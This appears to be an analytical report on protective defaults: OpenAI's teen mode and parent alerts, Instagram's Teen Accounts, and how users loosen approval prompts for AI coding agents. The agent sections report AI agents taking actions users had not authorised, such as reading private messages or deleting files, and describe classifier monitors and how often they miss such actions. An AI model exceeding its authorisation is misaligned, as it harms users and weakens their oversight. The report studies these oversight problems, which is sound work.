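OpenAI's teen safety plan for Japan repeats Altman's position that the company has to put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. OpenAI still supports giving them access. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares a ban until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or getting things done. That figure comes from a company with an obvious interest in young customers, and the same teenagers may also use ChatGPT for other things.

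Those who want stronger defaults doubt that OpenAI has earned this trust. The child safety experts interviewed in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) thought the company should have to prove itself first. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. Like a default home filter, the teen mode can reach children whose parents will never open a settings page. But the institute worries that the mode will give parents false confidence, as Britain's expert advisers worried about filters, and the failed alerts support that concern.

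ChatGPT gives teenagers some privacy from their parents. A linked parent can't read conversations, and a safety notification describes only the type of concern. Teenagers have less privacy from OpenAI, whose systems look for signs of danger and whose reviewers assess serious cases. Techlicious asked whether people are comfortable with AI companies deciding how to monitor private conversations in the name of protecting teenagers. Age prediction extends part of that monitoring to adults, because finding the teenagers requires examining everyone who hasn't verified their age.

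The notifications are most troubling when the parent is a danger to the child. Suppose a 15-year-old links accounts because a violent father insists, and later tells ChatGPT about self-harm. The alert would go to the father. Unlinking would stop future alerts, but it would also notify him. OpenAI limits what it shares, and says it would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent. That is probably right for most families. But a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, and OpenAI's published rules list no one else who could receive the alert.

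OpenAI lets adults name a "trusted contact", one person whom ChatGPT may notify if it detects a serious risk of suicide. Teenagers can't use this feature, but it might help those who are afraid of a parent. If they could name an aunt or a school counsellor, they would not have to choose between an alert to that parent and no alert at all. Some would choose badly, for example by picking a friend who does nothing, so there is a case for letting them choose only from adults whose role OpenAI can check.

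Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but withholds the improvements from adults because the harms are profitable. The more common complaint is that protecting teenagers reduces adults' freedom and privacy. Elgan gives too little weight to what adults lose when a chatbot won't discuss violence frankly, but has a point about the other protections. Few people would call it a loss of freedom if ChatGPT stopped implying that it had feelings. Adults can opt in to "Reduce sensitive content", but OpenAI says this does not give them all the protections that teenagers have.

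## How often users loosen protective settings on platforms and AI agents

Companies can record every change users make to their settings, so they could report how many people loosen protective settings. They publish few of these figures, and outsiders can rarely check them.

### Parental supervision on social platforms

Most large social platforms let parents link their account to a teenager's and see or limit some of what the teenager does. Like ChatGPT's first parental controls, this supervision is opt-in and requires both the parent and the teenager to take part.

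Few families have used the parental supervision tools on Snapchat and Instagram. Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, wrote in documents for the US Senate that 200,000 parents had linked to 400,000 teenagers' accounts, according to The Hill. About 60 million people under 18 used the app every day, so roughly one in 150 had a linked parent. On Instagram, fewer than 10 per cent of teenagers had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today.

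The Snapchat figure is the company's own count. The Instagram figure comes from unnamed people who knew the data and is only an upper limit. To check either figure, a researcher would need the number of linked accounts and the total number of teenagers' accounts, both broken down by age and country.

No public figure appears to exist for how many families use the parental controls in ChatGPT or Meta's AI assistant. Meta now shows parents who supervise a teenager on Instagram which topics the teenager has asked its assistant about. OpenAI could calculate take-up by dividing the number of teenagers linked to a parent's account by the number of accounts in its teen mode, but this would leave out teenagers whom its age prediction mistakes for adults.

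### Instagram's Teen Accounts

In September 2024, Meta announced that Instagram would automatically place users under 18 in Teen Accounts. These accounts are private by default and limit who can contact teenagers and what content they see. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen a setting.

According to Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, 97 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds in the United States have stayed in these restrictions. The page defends the company against lawsuits and does not give the underlying numbers.

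Instagram's retention figure is much higher than the 70 per cent that Sky reported for its filter, but Sky's customers could turn the filter off themselves, while a 14-year-old on Instagram has to persuade a parent. Suppose that 40 in 100 younger teenagers want looser settings, ten of them ask, and three parents agree. Retention is then 97 per cent, the same as if only three teenagers had wanted looser settings and all three had got them. In the first case, 37 teenagers stay in restrictions they don't want because they need permission to leave.

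Sixteen- and 17-year-olds would be a better test of the default, because they start with the same protections but can loosen most of them without a parent's permission. Meta's page gives no figure for this group. The company could also follow teenagers past their 16th birthdays, when they no longer need permission to change most settings but the defaults stay the same. If, for example, 3 per cent had loosened a setting at 15 and 30 per cent had done so six months after turning 16, the permission requirement would explain much of why they had kept the settings earlier.

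This comparison wouldn't work for settings that users can't loosen on their own. For example, Meta has added a content setting modelled on films rated suitable for ages 13 and over, and nobody under 18 can opt out of it without a parent's permission. *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) describes the setting's extension to more countries and to Facebook and Messenger.

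The 97 per cent may also include teenagers who avoid the restrictions. A 15-year-old who opens a second account with an adult's date of birth could still count as having stayed if the first account is unchanged. Meta says it uses AI to find such accounts. An outside researcher would need Meta to disclose how many it finds, how many teenagers ask a parent for looser settings, how many parents refuse, and whether a teenager who loosens one setting counts as having stayed.

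### Whether the Teen Accounts protections worked

Keeping default protections on does little good if they fail. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, argues that Instagram is failing to protect minors. For *Scary Feeds*, the campaign group Accountable Tech tested the default protections with a youth coalition and found that the accounts "do not always live up to Meta's promise".

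Meta told TIME that one critical report ignored the hundreds of millions of teenagers who were seeing less sensitive content, getting less unwanted contact and spending less time on Instagram at night. Both Meta and the report could be right, since a protection can reduce harm and still fail often. Campaigners' tests can show that failures happen, but not how often ordinary teenagers encounter them.

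Meta prefers a test by the security company Alice. According to EMARKETER's *Meta debuts global teen safety controls amid legal crackdown*, accounts on the default setting saw 68 per cent less mature content than accounts on competing services, and accounts on the stricter Limited Content setting saw 96 per cent less. If a competitor showed 100 mature posts, the default would show 32 and the stricter setting 4. The default therefore matters a good deal, because a family that never opens the settings would see eight times as much mature content as one that picks the stricter level.

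However, the comparison with competitors doesn't show what the default changed on Instagram. Measuring that would require random samples of the posts Instagram recommended to adults and to teenagers on each setting. Meta has some of this material. It says that hundreds of thousands of parents have rated more than 15 million pieces of content, and in April 2026 it asked parents in four countries to review posts that Facebook had recommended to teenagers in those countries.

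### How often people approve an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask the user for approval before they edit a file, run a command or send an email. A broadband company asks about its filter once, but an agent may ask hundreds of times a day. Users can loosen this protection by approving requests without reading them, writing a rule that allows some actions in advance, or turning the requests off.

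The most detailed figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. By default, it used to ask before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What users did | Result | Share of what |
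|---|---|---|
| Approved a request (earlier figure) | 93% | Requests |
| Approved a request (August 2026) | 97% | Requests |
| Rejected a plan for a whole task | 39% | Plans that Claude presented |
| Started with requests turned off | 25% | Interactive sessions |
| Ever turned requests off, or chose "don't ask again" for commands | 62% | Users |
| Wrote a rule allowing some commands | 49.5% | Active users of the command-line version |
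| Approved everything automatically, as newer users | About 20% | Sessions by users with fewer than 50 sessions |
| Approved everything automatically, as experienced users | Over 40% | Sessions by users with about 750 sessions |

The 97 per cent is a share of requests, so someone who answers 300 a day counts a hundred times as much towards it as someone who answers three. The 62 per cent is a share of users, including those who clicked "don't ask again" only once.

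A rule can be narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a particular test, or so broad that it removes the protection. Anthropic says 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent allow programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had effectively allowed everything, while in the second, about a quarter of all users had.

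The rise from 20 to over 40 per cent may also exaggerate the effect of experience. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and published the results five months later. To reach 750 sessions by then, a user had to average about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Anthropic could test this by tracking the same people from their first session.

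Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user steps in. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but intervening is too late once the agent has deleted the only copy of a folder. Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, about 0.8 per cent of actions, or eight in every 1,000, appeared irreversible, as classified by Claude itself.

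*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, provides one outside check on Anthropic's figures. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent, far less often than Anthropic had reported, though the two samples may contain different kinds of users. Checking the approval rates would require anonymised logs that record each approval request, the user's response, the response time and the number of earlier requests.

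### Whether people read what they approve

A 97 per cent approval rate can be consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if only one in 100 were dangerous. Researchers can test whether people are careless by planting a dangerous request and recording who refuses it.

Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

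Researchers call this decline prompt fatigue or approval fatigue. With each harmless request, users learn that clicking "approve" is safe and that reading wastes time. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 15 seconds to read, a careful user spends more than four hours reading for each dangerous request found. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

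The testers' 13.6 per cent may be too low for people working on their own code, since the testers had nothing to lose. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. But the main finding fits an independent experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval request refused only 45 per cent of unsafe actions, even though they had more reason to pay attention than Anthropic's testers, because reviewing was their only task and half of the requests were unsafe.

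People describe their own behaviour more favourably. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70 per cent among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43 per cent among those who hadn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more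 requests. Developers who carefully checked the agent's code were only slightly less likely to approve actions without close review (61 per cent, against 67 per cent of the others).

Some of these habits have led to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval contributed in 80 of them, and in 31 the user approved a request that didn't explain what the command would do. These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without incident.

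### Alternatives to asking about everything

The simplest way to reduce permission requests is a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely but can't reach anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent. The protection depends on someone setting up the boundary correctly, and many tasks need something from outside it.

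An agent can also ask the user to approve a plan for the whole task. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Some of those rejections will be about the quality of the plan rather than safety.

Anthropic's main answer is auto mode, in which an AI classifier takes over most approvals. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. Most other actions go through a two-stage check, like the one in Anthropic's second-generation classifiers for harmful requests. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide how to proceed.

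In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands the testers saw. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so combining their refusals with the classifier would have blocked just under 90 per cent. The classifier did less well in an earlier test, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic said then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

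Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Because these are percentages of flagged sessions, they don't show how common such harm was across all sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, for example, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would be harmful. To compare the modes, an outsider would need to know how many sessions of each kind the systems flagged and what sort of work people did in each mode.

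The coding company Cursor has a similar system, which is on by default for new users. In Cursor's post *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once. That figure measures only convenience, and they don't report how many dangerous actions the classifier misses.

Asking only about risky actions also doesn't guarantee that people will refuse them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action, a second was asked about only the ten that an AI model had picked out, and a third wrote rules in advance.

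| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model picks the actions to ask about | 10 | 54% |
| The user writes rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The model picked out all seven unrequested actions, but people approved almost half of them. Those who wrote rules chose "ask me" for 81 per cent, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The session was probably too short for fatigue to set in, so fewer approval requests might still help over a working day. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

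Better requests can help too. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 volunteers different versions of the same requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
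| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better may be due to chance. Handling 100 requests at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes, so this design is practical only for an agent that makes few requests.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, and anyone can switch back. In an October update, Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow, but did not say how many people had gone back to approving actions themselves.
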